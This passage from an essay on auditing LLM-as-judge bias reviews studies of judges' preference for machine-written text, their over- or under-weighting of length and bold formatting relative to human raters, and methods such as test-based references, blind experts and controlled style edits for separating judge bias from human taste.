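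Żatuchin then tested whether models prefer their own text beyond this shared preference. The equation was much like the one for a judge-by-source interaction, with terms for the writer, the chooser and a model choosing its own text. Models chose their own product descriptions over human ones 78.8% of the time, and chose other models' descriptions over human ones 77.5% of the time. Across products, paper abstracts and films, the extra preference for their own text was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6.

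A true extra preference of 5 points would have been significant about 97% of the time. An audit for self-preference alone would therefore have found almost nothing wrong with models that differed from people by more than 40 points. The models are several generations old, though, and the reanalysis can't show whether newer ones behave the same way.

The results for paper abstracts are harder to interpret because, in the 2024 version, people also preferred GPT-4's abstracts. When they had a preference, they chose GPT-4's abstracts 167 times and the human ones 88 times, or 65% for GPT-4. The eight LLMs chose GPT-4's abstracts between 52% and 82% of the time. Laurito and colleagues call this result inconclusive because GPT-4 may write better abstracts. They add that an abstract's style can be legitimate evidence of how well the paper is written, which is less true of a product description.

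*Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer but small models. Nine judges with roughly 1 to 12 billion parameters compared human-written and LLM-written summaries of news articles and how-to guides. The human summaries were all about 100 words long, and the LLMs were told to write the same amount. None of the judges chose the human summary often. Most judges preferred the LLM's summary more strongly when it shared fewer words and phrases with the human one. When the two were very similar, judges tended to choose by their position in the prompt.

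Because the summaries were matched for length, the judges probably didn't just prefer longer text. They also chose many summaries by a model with only 1 billion parameters, which fits a preference for a common style. But no people compared the summaries, so the judges may have agreed because the LLMs wrote better ones.

### Where judges depart from people

To find out which features LLM judges value differently from people, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, developed a statistical model called Bridge. It describes the judge's underlying score as

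    judge's score = β × human score + γ₁ × feature₁ + γ₂ × feature₂ + ...

Both scores are positions on a continuous scale that underlies the actual ratings. A positive γ means the judge rewards a feature more than people do, and a negative γ means it rewards the feature less.

Maia Polo and colleagues began with 47 features, such as length, bold text and creativity, and combined the ones that were closely correlated. They fitted the model to six judges and two datasets. The first dataset, BigGen Bench, has about 2,800 responses that people rated on five levels. The second is 5,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous models' answers. The table shows the results for length and bold text, all significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

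| Judge | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Chatbot Arena | Bold text, Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | +0.25 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | +0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | +0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | +0.77 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | +0.66 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | +0.62 |

In both datasets, all six judges gave less credit for length than people did. On Chatbot Arena, they also gave less credit for creative and engaging answers and more for bold text. Bold text made almost no difference on BigGen Bench, so that preference may depend on the task or the raters.

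The results for length can be consistent with earlier reports that LLM judges favour long answers. If judges add 0.3 points for a longer answer and people add 0.5, γ is −0.2 even though the judges reward length.

Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the judges have similar profiles because they were trained similarly. The six judges are not very diverse, since three come from OpenAI and Selene-1-Mini is based on Llama 3.1 8B. But every judge in a dataset was also compared with the same human ratings. If Chatbot Arena's users care unusually little about bold text, all six judges will seem to like it too much. The similar profiles could therefore come from a preference the judges share, an unusual preference among the people, or both.

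Random errors by the judges could also contribute. Suppose a judge has no length bias but often misjudges quality, and people tend to prefer longer answers because they are more complete. Length then helps predict the human ratings even after the statistical model accounts for the judge's score, which produces a negative γ. This might explain why GPT-4.1, probably the strongest of the six judges, has the smallest coefficients for length. Random errors are a less likely explanation for the bold text result, because they would produce a positive γ only if people tended to prefer answers with less bold text.

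### References that could break the tie

An auditor can separate *c* from *h* with a reference that doesn't respond to style. For example, they could compare how often judges pass human-written and LLM-written programs that fail the same tests. If all judges wrongly pass 10% of the human-written programs and 25% of the LLM-written ones, people's taste can't explain the difference, because the tests determined which programs were wrong. Misunderstandings that the judges share with the LLMs that wrote the programs could still explain it. Tests also can't measure qualities such as clarity or tact.

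For those qualities, the best available reference is often an expert who doesn't know who wrote the text. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) found that raters had little preference between human and machine-written texts without labels, but when labels were swapped, they were biased against texts labelled as AI-generated. If labels were visible, *h* would be negative and even fair judges would seem to favour machine-written text.

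Blind experts can still prefer a style, but the auditor may be able to bound the size of that preference. If *c* − *h* is 0.6 points and the experts' own preference is at most 0.2 points in either direction, the judges' bonus is between 0.4 and 0.8. The auditor can check that bound by using several groups of experts with different tastes. If the result hardly changes between groups, it's less likely to come from one group's habits, although a preference that all the experts share would still go unnoticed.

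Controlled edits, as in the earlier example with headings, don't require a quality rating. Suppose a human-written text scores 7.0 and a machine-written one 8.0. Editors then rewrite each in the other's style without changing its content. If the human-written text rises to 7.8 and the machine-written one falls to 7.3, style accounts for about 0.75 points of the original gap and content for about 0.25. Editing in both directions helps avoid mistaking an effect of the rewriting itself for an effect of style.

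This design measures the judges' response to style directly, even if all the judges share the same preference. But someone still has to decide whether the style is part of quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared responses in plain prose with responses in markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold text. Markdown might be easier to read, so two people also chose which response they would prefer to read and use. Four of the five LLM judges chose markdown 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the people did. The comparison used only 30 pairs and two people, one of them the paper's first author, so it is weak evidence about readers in general.

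People also reward length and polish. Whether this makes their ratings no better a standard than the judges' own scores depends on what the score is supposed to measure. If the goal is to predict which answers people will like, their taste is part of the construct, and *c* − *h* is the bias the auditor wants to find. Maia Polo and colleagues recommend correcting judges relative to people for this reason. Removing a preference that both share would make the judges' scores less like human ones.

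If the goal is to measure correctness, the objection is serious, but a comparison with people can still be informative. When people also give undeserved credit for a feature and the judges give even more, *c* − *h* understates the judges' bias. When the judges give less credit than people, as with length in the Bridge study, they may still be giving too much. To find out, the auditor would have to compare long and short answers that score the same on a correctness check, or lengthen answers without adding content.
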